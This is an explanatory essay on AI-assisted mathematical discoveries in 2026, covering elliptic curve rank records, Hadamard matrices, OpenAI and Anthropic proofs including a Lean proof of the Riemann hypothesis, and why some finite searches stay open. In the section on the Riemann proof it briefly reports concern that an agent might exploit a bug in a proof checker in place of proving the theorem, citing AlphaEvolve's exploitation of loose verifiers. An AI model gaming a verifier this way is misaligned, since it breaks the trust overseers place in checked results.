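- *A Hadamard matrix of order 668.* This is a square table of +1s and −1s with 668 rows, any two of which agree in exactly half of their positions. Anthropic's solution came from three people and Claude.
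- *An elliptic curve of rank at least 30.* Claude found it with two people, Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell.

Epoch AI changed its labels because of these solutions. At first it counted a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from AI, so it listed the M23 problem as solved by humans. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for cases where AI was essential but did not work alone, and it suggests counting these as AI solutions when a yes-or-no answer is needed.

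All three answers are single finite objects. By itself, this is weak evidence about AI, because the collection leans heavily towards such problems. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, the mathematician Dan Romik predicted that for at least a year AI breakthroughs would be fairly short and would mostly be counterexamples or rare objects. The prediction about counterexamples and rare objects soon failed. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October release included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, which would have disturbed the expected pattern of the primes, do not exist, a result that no example could have proved. The prediction about length has held up better, since Barreto soon produced a three-page version of the proof.

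Daniel Litt, another member of the editorial board, points out that with record-breaking problems we can judge only afterwards whether a model did something new or was "just scaling up existing ideas, or compute". The elliptic curve problem is a good test because people had already tried scaling up both.

### What the rank of an elliptic curve measures

An elliptic curve is the graph of an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. Number theorists look for its rational points, which are points whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. One is (3, 5), since 3³ − 2 = 25. The tangent at (3, 5) meets the curve again at another rational point, (129/100, 383/1000). Drawing more tangents and lines through pairs of known points, and reflecting points in the horizontal axis, produces infinitely many rational points on this curve.

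On the curve y² = x³ − 2, every rational point comes from (3, 5) in this way. Some other curves need more starting points. A curve's *rank* is the number of starting points needed to reach all its rational points, apart from a finite number of special ones. This curve has rank 1, and almost all elliptic curves seem to have rank 0 or 1.

A curve has rank at least 30 if it has 30 independent points, meaning that none of them can be derived from the others. Such points are a witness for high rank, and a program can check them by calculating a 30 by 30 table of numbers that measure how the points are related. If the determinant of the table is not zero, the points are independent. Proving that the rank is no higher is much harder, and for the record curves mathematicians can do it only by assuming famous conjectures.

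Nobody knows whether the ranks of elliptic curves have a limit. A new record can't prove that they don't, because it only shows that any limit must be at least that high. Similarly, finding good colourings for Pythagorean triples up to some number didn't prove that the colouring could go on forever.

### Searching only in promising families

High-rank curves are far too rare for a search through all possible equations. The method that the number theorist Noam Elkies set out in *Three lectures on elliptic surfaces and curves of high rank* (2007) starts from a K3 surface, a kind of curved surface that we can slice into infinitely many elliptic curves. The search then has four steps:

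1. Find a surface and a way of slicing it for which one set of formulas gives many independent points on almost every slice. Elkies found one with 17, and this is the most that any K3 surface can give over the rational numbers.
2. Pick out slices by choosing values of a single number t.
3. Give each slice a quick score for how likely it is to have extra points. The usual score counts the curve's solutions modulo many primes, since curves of high rank tend to have more.
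4. Search the best slices for points that the formulas do not give.

In 2006 this produced a curve of rank at least 28, when the previous record was 24. The two large coefficients in its equation have 56 and 83 digits, but the fraction t = −9529/5471 is enough to identify the curve within the family. The theory of surfaces therefore made the search space far smaller.

The record then stood for 18 years. Quanta Magazine's *New Elliptic Curve Breaks 18-Year-Old Record* (2024) describes how Zev Klagsbrun, who had faster code and more computing power, persuaded Elkies to try again. Klagsbrun could sift tens of trillions of slices, whereas Elkies had sifted millions. They found many unusual curves but none that beat the record of 28.

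Four years later they tried other ways of slicing the same surface. There were hundreds, most of them unpromising, and by accident they found another one that guarantees 17 points. In August 2024 it gave them a curve with 12 further independent points, and so a rank of at least 29. Millions of times more computing on the old family had not broken the record, but running the same code on the new family did. The new family might not have been enough without the faster code, though.

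### From 29 to 32 in two months

| Date | Rank at least | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 24 | Martin and McMillen |
| May 2006 | 28 | Elkies |
| August 2024 | 29 | Elkies and Klagsbrun |
| 20 August 2026 | 30 | Claude, Alpöge and Howell |
| 23 August 2026 | 31 | Claude, Alpöge and Howell |
| By 17 October 2026 | 32 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li |

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Howell, a cryptographer, used an internal version of Claude and a relatively simple prompt, though both know the field well (Bischoff, 2026, *Anthropic's AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*). The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's page for *curve #273* lists the 30 points of their first curve, so anyone can check the result without knowing how they found it.

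They may not have been the first to reach rank 30. Costa and Lozano-Robledo (2026), in *Elliptic Curve Rank Growth in Multi-Quadratic Extensions*, list a different rank-30 curve by Elkies and Klagsbrun and date it to 2025. That would fit with Elkies (2026) calling Claude's curve the first *published* one of rank 30 in *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell–Weil rank 17, I*.

Epoch AI set the problem hoping that any AI solution would come from "a useful new idea" (*Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*). It is hard to say whether one did, because Alpöge and Howell had not revealed their method by 25 August. Elkies checked that neither of their curves belongs to the family that gave him rank 28. As far as he knows, every curve above rank 24 found before the summer of 2026 came from his one surface, so Claude's team at least looked somewhere else. But Elkies and Klagsbrun also found a new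 family in 2024, and they did it within the existing method.

Elkies and Klagsbrun regained the record within two months. Ritik Jain and Samuel Li had meanwhile found several more curves of rank at least 31, and Li then joined Elkies and Klagsbrun in finding the curve of rank 32.

The clearest gain is speed, as the record rose by one in the 18 years before 2026 and then by three in two months. AI also helped beyond the search. Elkies had never published the full equation of his surface, whose coefficients contain about 800 digits. He expected others to work it out from his notes, but nobody did for almost twenty years. In August 2026, a day before the curve of rank 30 appeared, Michael Rubinstein sent him the equation, which Rubinstein had reconstructed with Claude and Grok.

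The record for infinitely many curves has not improved in the same way. In 2006 Elkies announced that infinitely many curves have rank at least 19, and in August 2026 he still knew of no better result. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that an infinite family with a guaranteed rank of 22 would contradict the strongest evidence that ranks have a limit. Such a family would need a different kind of surface, because no K3 surface can guarantee a rank above 17, and Elkies has reached only 19 by modifying his own K3 surface.

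## The 2026 proofs found by language models

The solved Erdős problems were a small part of a larger change in 2026, when language models began to produce complete proofs of famous conjectures. Most of these conjectures could not have been settled by finding a single finite object. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. In November Levent Alpöge, who had found record elliptic curves with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that they had also found together.

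Mathematicians disagree about whether language models search, invent or do both. The companies have only partly explained how the models found these proofs, and people have read some of the proofs closely and others hardly at all.

### How a model looks for a proof

A language model writes text in small pieces called *tokens*, choosing each according to how likely it is to come next. Before answering a hard question, it writes a long chain of working, which may include trying a lemma, finding a gap and returning to an earlier step. A system can produce many chains at once, compare the results and discard the weak ones. This is a search through arguments instead of graphs or colourings, and the model's training determines which arguments it tries first.

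Running many chains helps only if the system can recognise a correct proof. Suppose each chain has a 1% chance of ending in one. Then 300 independent chains have a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and on average they produce 3 correct proofs and 297 wrong ones. If a reviewing model accepts every correct proof but also 5% of the wrong ones, it accepts about 18 proofs, of which about 15 are wrong.

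Lean avoids this problem because a computer checks every step. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. In November, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that no AI result with a Lean proof had needed retracting yet, while several others had.

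Early in 2026, people still did some of the filtering. When OpenAI tried a model on the first batch of First Proof problems, its staff sometimes suggested returning to strategies that had looked fruitful, and asked the model to expand some proofs after experts had commented on them. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that by July the company had a simple prompting strategy that generated proofs automatically. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

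Anthropic used a more elaborate arrangement to find an August 2026 result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Its account, *How the two-thirds argument was found*, describes one agent acting as coordinator and covers sixty launches, including a fresh start. A note in the paper, Claude (2026), credits the model with the argument and Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the work.

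Claude compiled the account of the search from the logs, and no person wrote or edited any of it. OpenAI's ten summaries of its model's reasoning are also condensed. Outsiders therefore know how these searches went mostly from what models wrote afterwards, and these accounts may make the searches look tidier than they were.

### What the companies have disclosed

The October release contained 722 manuscripts on the 372 problems. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), so it produced a result on about 9% of them. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. On that count, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted.

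The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this is 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much on average as successful ones, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

These numbers are small for a search. A twenty-page proof takes roughly 20,000 tokens to write, so even 20 million tokens are enough for only about a thousand drafts. FunSearch used about a million samples from its language model on one cap set problem, and the solver for the Pythagorean triples worked through 40 billion pieces. A system that finds a proof in the equivalent of a thousand drafts must already be very good at choosing which arguments to try. It gets that ability from training, which takes far more computing and isn't counted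 in these figures.

The mix of results also differs from what generating and testing candidates would produce. Only 78 of the 372 are counterexamples, and most of the rest are general proofs.

OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results. It also said that the strongest result in number theory did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that the result took much more computing than average. The mathematician Henry Wilton complained in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the company had not explained how it selected problems or how often it failed. The total of 4,000 partly addresses this complaint, but it is not enough to compare the failures with the successes.

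OpenAI disclosed less about ten earlier results, published in the summer. It said each cost under $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that it did not say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. According to a rumour that theHigherGeometer repeated from a mathematician's blog, there were about 500 attempts, which would mean a success rate of 2%.

### Unit distance: number theory for a question about points

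The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős started from a square grid. In a large grid, any point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 = 0² + 5² = 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns all those distances into 1. Some numbers are sums of two squares in more ways, and using 1,105 in place of 25 gives each point away from the edge 32 others at distance 1 after rescaling.

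Erdős made the count of pairs grow slightly faster than n by choosing such numbers for larger and larger grids. He conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above 0, the count stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

No single arrangement of points can refute a statement about growth, so searching for one would have been useless. The OpenAI model constructed an infinite family of arrangements that beats n^(1+δ) for one fixed δ. It replaced the grid with points from much larger number systems from algebraic number theory, a field far from the geometry of distances. Erdős's grid already used number theory, through sums of two squares, but the new proof needs a far deeper theorem.

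This case is fairly clear on two of the three questions from the first section. The proof depends almost entirely on its central idea, and a specialist can explain its 18 pages. The amount of computing involved is harder to judge. MindStudio's *Did an Unreleased OpenAI Model Solve 10 Open Math Problems?*, a post on a software company's blog, repeats an unsourced claim that a later model solved the problem in about 48% of single attempts. Even if that is right, the proof had been public since May and may have been in the later model's training data.

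### Unique Games: a code nobody had seen

A *unique game* is a puzzle in which each variable takes one of k values, and each rule links two variables so that the value of either one fixes the value of the other. For example, if x, y and z can each be 0, 1 or 2, and adding 1 to 2 gives 0, then the rules y = x + 1, z = y + 1 and x = z + 1 can all hold at once. If the last rule is x = z instead, at most two of the three can hold.

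When all the rules can hold together, it is easy to find the values. We guess one variable, follow the rules from there, and try another guess if they clash. The Unique Games Conjecture, due to Subhash Khot, concerns puzzles that are almost solvable. Roughly, the conjecture is that if k, the number of values a variable can take, is large enough, no fast method can tell puzzles in which 99% of the rules can hold from puzzles in which at most 1% can, assuming P and NP are different. It implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation method is as hard as solving the problem exactly.

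Proofs of this kind usually replace each value with a long string of bits, so that a test can catch a false answer by reading only a few of them. The classic choice is the *long code*, in which the code word for value i lists the i-th bit of every k-bit string. For k = 2 the strings are 00, 01, 10 and 11, so value 1 becomes 0011 and value 2 becomes 0101. A *noise test* picks a random k-bit string, flips each bit with a small probability, and checks whether the entries for the original and altered strings match. A genuine code word nearly always passes, because its entry changes only if bit i flips. Apart from trivial cases such as all zeros, strings that look nothing like a code word fail more often.

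The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the messages that Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, sent him on the night of the release. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", and she called the code "some alien craziness". It is built recursively and is neither the long code nor the later short code.

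Here too an idea made the problem tractable. Testing puzzles could not have proved a statement about every possible fast method. A Lean proof confirms the result, but the written proof does badly on the third question. Moshkovitz found it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", with many references to earlier work and no explanation of how it gets around known obstacles. She had to ask Astra to assemble one central claim from statements scattered throughout the paper.

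Some of this is poor writing. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) reports that his co-blogger Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better version and got one. A deeper question is whether the proof needs the strange code. Moshkovitz still suspects that there is a proof using the half-space code, which she considers natural. If someone finds it, the new code will seem unnecessary, though still original.

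Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that rumours of the AI proof reached the field on 11 September, and that three computer scientists then rushed to publish a milestone result of their own.

### Landau–Siegel zeros: three pages within a month

The zeta function and its relatives, the *L-functions*, encode how the primes are distributed. Under the generalised Riemann hypothesis, these functions are zero only at points with real part 1/2, apart from some trivial exceptions. A Landau–Siegel zero would be an extreme counterexample, a zero on the real line very close to 1. Numerical checks had made such zeros seem unlikely but could not rule them out, because there are infinitely many L-functions.

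OpenAI's October release contained a proof that they do not exist. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians then posted simpler and simpler versions. Ben Green of the University of Oxford worked out a reformulation in conversations with Astra, and noted that "no human originality is claimed." Terence Tao called the reformulation particularly elegant. Three others used Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to refine it, and by early November one of them, the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto, had a three-page version. He wanted to use more elementary, classical tools, and the proof became shorter as a side effect.

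This is the best example of an AI proof that can be compressed. Models also helped compress it, which makes credit harder to assign. Bryce Kerr, who assembled another version, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI for the big picture, fills in the details himself and asks more questions when he gets stuck.

Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal and others had spent decades trying to prove the result. The short version of the proof takes three pages of mostly classical mathematics, which is good evidence that they had lacked a way to combine known tools. Its brevity also suggests that the length of a first AI proof is a poor measure of how hard the problem is.

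### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the trivial ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. If so, Aaronson explains, the number of primes up to n differs by not much more than √n from what we would expect if each number x were prime with probability 1/ln(x).

Alpöge published his proof on 20 November as Lean code with a four-page note. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the size of the code as 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with no comments. Alpöge also drafted a version in ordinary prose with Claude, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, but decided not to publish it. As with the 200-terabyte proof for the Pythagorean triples, people can check the Lean proof by machine but can't read it.

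Volunteers compiled the code, confirmed that the final theorem matches the existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, and ran several independently written checkers. The Lean and Mathlib communities announced the next day that they had full confidence in the proof. One of the checkers comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. Its author started it because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in such programs. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner recalls people worrying that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, much as AlphaEvolve exploited loose verifiers. He had not seen an agent do this without being asked to.

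The main idea goes back to Stepanov's method, which mathematicians used to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeated ones. If such a polynomial vanishes five times over at every point of a set, the set has at most 20 points. But nobody knew what "vanishing five times over" should mean for ordinary whole numbers.

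According to Alpöge's announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the solution was to imitate repeated vanishing with a long chain of *theta lifts*, a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry. Claude suggested that the chain for a sum over the numbers up to X should have about √X links, or about a thousand for the numbers up to a million.

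Alpöge writes that he decided to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him towards the end. The timeline in his announcement begins on 6 October with a result from OpenAI's release and ends on 16 November. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report that contrasts the months Alpöge spent guiding Claude with the single prompts behind most of the October results. This doesn't show how far Claude would have got alone, but Alpöge clearly chose the direction.

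After a very early look, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the code seems to draw on the full power of the Langlands program, a set of results that connects number theory with symmetry, and of modern arithmetic geometry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, thinks the code uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

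*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* maps every file and uses a classifier to guess each one's field of mathematics. The guesses agree with a language model's reading only about half the time. Another reader has matched the steps in Alpöge's timeline to parts of the code by searching for names and reading some of the files.

The more of the proof is numerical checking, the more it resembles the exhaustive proofs of earlier sections. The treemap can colour files by how many digits they contain, but that is a crude guide, because a file full of numbers need not be a check and a long calculation may be written with few digits. The dependencies between files are a better guide. The longest chain, in which each file uses the one before, has 203 files. This suggests a theory built up in layers, unlike the million cubes of the triples proof, which were separate cases that a computer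 could solve in any order.

For now, nobody can explain the proof from beginning to end, including Alpöge, who writes that he has not yet mastered large parts of it. He expects others to simplify it enormously, perhaps very soon. Aaronson thinks that distilling the ideas will probably take years. The number of lines in the Lean proof doesn't show whether it can be simplified, since the Lean version of the unit distance proof is also vastly longer than the written one. The quarter of a million pages of prose are a worse sign, although nobody has edited that draft and it could be shorter.

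### How far people have digested the proofs

When Tao wrote about the Riemann proof, he ranked it the least "digested" of three results. The other two show that, under the equations of fluid flow, a smooth flow can break down in finite time. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, with heavy use of AI, had written a readable proof for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. For the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, Alpöge and Buckmaster had a paper with a clear strategy that still needed to be written up properly.

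The Navier–Stokes proof combines computing with ideas. A computer builds an approximate solution that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, and a theorem then shows that an exact solution exists nearby. Tao notes that this was one of the routes experts had expected to work.

The table adds other proofs from 2026 to Tao's three, in rough order.

| Result | What people can read | How well they understand it |
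|---|---|---|
| No Landau–Siegel zeros | Several rewritten proofs, the shortest three pages long | Number theorists have restated it in simpler terms |
| Breakdown for the Euler equations (Tao's list) | A readable paper and a Lean proof | Most digested of Tao's three |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | A 199-page paper and a Lean proof | Number theorists have unpacked the argument |
| Breakdown for the Navier–Stokes equations (Tao's list) | A rough paper and a Lean proof | Strategy clear, write-up unfinished |
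| Unique Games Conjecture | A paper that experts find very hard to read, and Claude's rewrite | Experts were only beginning to follow it in October |
| Riemann hypothesis (Tao's list) | Lean code and a short note | Nobody can explain all of it |

A Lean proof and a written proof may contain different arguments. In September, OpenAI announced a proof for a different version of the Navier–Stokes problem, and Torres describes a study that found the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. In such a case, people who learn the written argument are not learning the one that the computer checked.

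In September, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-made solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. He argued that the problem matters to mathematicians less for its applications than for what they learn by working on it. The Landau–Siegel case is encouraging on this point, since people and models made the proof much simpler within a month. The independent group that advised OpenAI called the October release "the beginning, not the completion, of the process of human understanding".

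### Recombination or invention

The best example of recombining known ideas is another October result, the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*. It rules out zeros with real part above 7/8, where the full hypothesis allows only 1/2. Previously, nobody could exclude zeros from any strip of fixed width. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University called it the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far, but Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, describes it as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected such a result to need new concepts, but it did not. Leech and colleagues likewise find that its main contribution is to make two existing methods of comparison work together, though the paper also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes.

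Marcelo Campos had said much the same about the Ramsey numbers, where a model made an important change to an existing idea. On this view, a model that can draw on the whole literature and quickly try combinations will solve every problem that needs only published ideas, but will get stuck on any that needs a new one.

Moshkovitz's reaction to the Unique Games proof is the best evidence on the other side. She knows the codes that people have tried, had hoped to prove the conjecture herself, and has no stake in OpenAI's reputation. But she wrote her messages on the night of the release, and a closer reading may yet show that the code derives from something older. Alpöge's account of Claude's suggestion about theta lifts supports the same side, but he works for Anthropic, and few people can yet judge how the suggestion fits into the proof.

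Roman Sauer's reaction shows why the two positions are hard to separate. His favourite trick, which he had used in a paper with Sabine Braun, replaces a geometric space with a related object from another field. In October he found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, he wrote, "could not be farther apart". He still called the solutions "deeply creative", and recalled the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they use again and again. Gasarch makes a similar point by joking that AI merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly, "as opposed to most mathematicians who come up with new ideas".

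All four proofs contain insight by the usual test, which is whether a new argument makes most of the checking unnecessary. Some of them combine old parts, but if that ruled out insight, it would rule out much of human mathematics too. A more useful question is where the limits are. The Landau–Siegel and quasi-Riemann proofs are evidence that known tools can prove much more than experts believed, but not that models can supply a missing tool. The Unique Games code is the most important case for judging whether they can.

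Repeating the attempts would help show how much the search depended on luck. When Epoch AI did this with the Erdős problems, Astra solved two of them every time, so those proofs did not depend much on luck. Outsiders have no such figures for the strange code or the chain of theta lifts. If the same model found the code in most of its attempts, that would suggest its training leads it there, whereas one success in a thousand would mean the result depended much more on the filter.

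## Finite problems that search has not settled, and why

A finite question can stay open for decades even though a computer could in principle answer it by working through a list. At the start of 2026, the usual examples were the Hadamard matrix of order 668, the projective plane of order 12 and the sixth Busy Beaver value. The first was settled in August, and the other two still appear to be open.

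### The gap at order 668

In a Hadamard matrix, any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The order must be 1, 2 or a multiple of 4, and the Hadamard conjecture says that every multiple of 4 is possible. Old methods cover most orders, and *Constructing Hadamard matrices* (Cook, 2026) describes two of them. The first combines four copies of one matrix, with the signs of one copy reversed, to make a matrix of twice the order. The second, Paley's method, uses an odd prime power q to make a matrix of order q + 1 if q leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, or 2(q + 1) if it leaves remainder 1. Neither method reaches 668. Doubling would need a matrix of order 334, which is not a multiple of 4, and Paley's method would need 667 or 333 to be a prime power, but 667 is 23 × 29 and 333 is 9 × 37.

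A table with 668 rows has 446,224 entries, so nobody tries to search all such tables. *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual shortcut, which builds the matrix from four short sequences of signs. Each sequence fills a square block in which every row is the previous row shifted by one place. To test the sequences, we compare each one with a shifted copy of itself and subtract the number of disagreements from the number of agreements. The four results must add up to the same fixed number for every shift.

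This method settled order 92. Computer searches later found Hadamard matrices of orders 268 (in 1985) and 428, which left 668 as the smallest unsettled order for about twenty years. Each restriction on the sequences makes the search smaller but may also exclude every solution. If the four sequences have to be symmetric, for example, there are none of length 35, 47, 53 or 59, although Hadamard matrices of the corresponding orders exist. One known way to construct a matrix of order 668 needed four sequences of length 56 that meet stricter conditions, and searches for such sequences have only reached length 46. Shalom Eliahou had found a near miss, a table with 668 rows in which the number of agreements minus disagreements between any two different rows is a multiple of 64 but not always zero.

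On 12 August 2026 Levent Alpöge and two colleagues, working with Claude, announced Hadamard matrices for 668 and the eleven other missing orders below 2,000. The mathematician Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, checked the result on his phone. The matrix of order 668 is built from a border and four sequences of 166 signs, which gives 664 free signs, or about 10²⁰⁰ choices. The signs must satisfy conditions at 83 different shifts. If these conditions behaved like independent totals of coin tosses, about one choice in 10¹⁰⁰ would meet them all. About 10¹⁰⁰ solutions would then exist, but they would be too sparse for random guessing to have a realistic chance of finding one.

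The announcement did not explain the method, so Egan and colleagues looked for clues in the matrices. For order 1948, the signs in each sequence repeat in a pattern that leaves 220 free choices instead of 1,948. In that matrix and four others, the sequences are also unusually even in their frequency content, which suggests that the search was limited to such sequences. The matrix of order 668 has neither feature. Nechita guesses that the method combined new ideas, a very strong model, a lot of computing and a program that kept improving a score. Without the method, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

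Egan and colleagues have since found matrices for 16 of the 133 orders up to 10,000 that were still missing. While they were writing, other people supplied matrices for 22 more, 13 of them from a product theorem without any search. The smallest of the 95 remaining orders is 2396.

### A plane of order 12 and a sixth Busy Beaver

A projective plane of order 12 would have 157 points and 157 lines, so it could be written as a table of 24,649 zeros and ones. The theorem that rules out order 6 applies only to orders that leave remainder 1 or 2 when divided by 4, so it does not cover 12. The proof for order 10 depended on adding rows modulo 2, which works well because 10 is divisible by 2 but not by 4. The corresponding argument for order 12 uses arithmetic modulo 3, and it has not led to a search that anyone could finish.

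Assuming some symmetry would shrink the search for a projective plane of order 12, as it often does for Hadamard matrices. But in the 1980s Zvonimir Janko and Tran van Trung showed that the number of symmetries of such a plane can have no prime factors other than 2 and 3, and later work excluded several of the remaining cases. If the plane exists, it probably has little or no symmetry that could narrow the search.

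With the sixth Busy Beaver value, the difficulty is instead in analyzing individual machines. There are 25¹², or about 6 × 10¹⁶, Turing machines with six states and two symbols, roughly 3,600 times as many as with five states. A computer could handle a list of that length after the kind of pruning used in settling the fifth value. But in 2025 the contributor mxdys found the current record-holder, which stops only after more steps than a tower of ten million 10s, each the exponent of the one below. Nobody can run a machine for that long, so confirming that it stops requires a proof.

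Whether another six-state machine, called Antihydra, ever stops depends on simple arithmetic. Start with 8 and repeatedly multiply by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. The machine stops if there are ever more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, it almost certainly runs forever. Proving that it does would take new mathematics about a sequence that looks random, and the sixth busy beaver value can't be settled without that proof.

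### Colouring the lines between 43 points

The Ramsey number R(5,5) lies between 43 and 46. It is 43 if and only if every colouring of the lines between 43 points in red and blue contains five points whose connecting lines are all the same colour.

Each of the 43 points connects to the 42 others, which makes 43 × 42 / 2 = 903 lines. Each line has two possible colours, so there are 2⁹⁰³ colourings, or about 6.8 × 10²⁷¹. Adding one more point would add 43 lines and multiply the number of colourings by nearly nine trillion.

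Many of these colourings differ only in how we label the points. There are 43! ways to label them, about 6.0 × 10⁵², and dividing by that number leaves about 1.1 × 10²¹⁹. Counting colourings that differ only by swapping red and blue as the same halves this to about 5.6 × 10²¹⁸. Dividing by 43! undercounts the patterns, because a colouring with symmetry has fewer than 43! different labellings. With five points, 1,024 colourings divided by 120 labellings gives 8.5, but there are 34 different patterns. With 43 points, symmetric colourings are so rare that the error is negligible.

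A machine that had tested 10¹⁸ colourings a second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10³⁵ by now. Removing the symmetry takes 53 digits off the number of colourings but still leaves far too many to test one by one.

The size of the space still doesn't explain why this problem is open, as the table shows.

| Question | Candidates before any reduction | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean Pythagorean triples up to 7,825 | 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings | Settled in 2016 |
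| Hadamard matrix of order 668 | 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ tables | Found in August 2026 |
| Projective plane of order 12 | 2²⁴⁶⁴⁹ tables | Apparently open |
| Colouring for R(5,5) on 43 points | 2⁹⁰³ colourings | Open |
| Sixth Busy Beaver value | 6 × 10¹⁶ machines | Apparently open |

The two problems with the smallest search spaces are still open. For the colouring problem, a likely reason is that a solver must colour many lines before it can rule anything out. Each clause in the Pythagorean triples formula involves three numbers, so colouring two of them can force the third. In the colouring problem, the ten lines between any five points cannot all be the same colour, so a solver must colour nine of them the same way before it can deduce the colour of the tenth. A random colouring breaks this rule in about 1,880 of the 962,598 groups of five points, but a partial colouring often breaks it in none until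 very late in the search.

### Pigeons and holes

Sometimes mathematicians can prove that a whole type of search must fail. The best-known example is the pigeonhole principle, which says that n + 1 pigeons can't fit into n holes without two of them sharing.

To give the pigeonhole problem to a SAT solver, we use one true/false variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole. With four pigeons and three holes, there are 12 variables. Four clauses say that each pigeon sits in some hole, and 18 more say that no two pigeons share a particular hole. The solver has to show that the 22 clauses can't all be true at once.

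Solvers that learn clauses reason by resolution, which derives "y or z" from "x or y" and "not x, or z", for example. Every clause they learn comes from such steps, so they need at least as many steps as the shortest resolution proof. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that every resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with the number of holes. A solver that uses only resolution therefore can't avoid this growth with a faster computer, a better guessing rule or a better choice of which clauses to keep.

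People see the answer at once because they count. A proof system that works with sums instead of clauses can do the same. Let a, b and c be 1 if three particular pigeons are in a certain hole and 0 if not. The clauses say that a + b, b + c and a + c are each at most 1. Then:

1. Adding the three inequalities gives 2a + 2b + 2c ≤ 3.
2. Dividing by 2 gives a + b + c ≤ 1.5.
3. The left side is a whole number, so a + b + c ≤ 1.

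Repeating this argument with larger groups of pigeons shows that each hole contains at most one pigeon. Adding over all the holes then gives at most n pigeons, while adding over the pigeons gives at least n + 1, a contradiction. The number of steps grows only like a power of n.

The pigeonhole principle is the clearest case in which we can prove that an idea replaces a search, because Haken's theorem covers every resolution proof. The theorem applies only to resolution, though, and a solver can avoid this limit by reasoning with sums, using the symmetry between pigeons, or introducing new variables. Such solvers exist, but somebody had to build these ideas into them, and they are often slower on formulas where the ideas don't help.

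Counting may not be the missing idea in other problems. In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that random formulas with enough clauses also need exponentially long resolution proofs, and those formulas have no obvious pattern to count. Nobody knows whether R(5,5) is like them or whether counting is the missing idea. The proof that R(5,5) is at most 46 combined sums and inequalities with a search, so counting helps, but it has not been enough to find the exact value.

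### Goldbach and Collatz

Some questions, such as Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes, have no known finite reduction. Tomás Oliveira e Silva and colleagues have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception.

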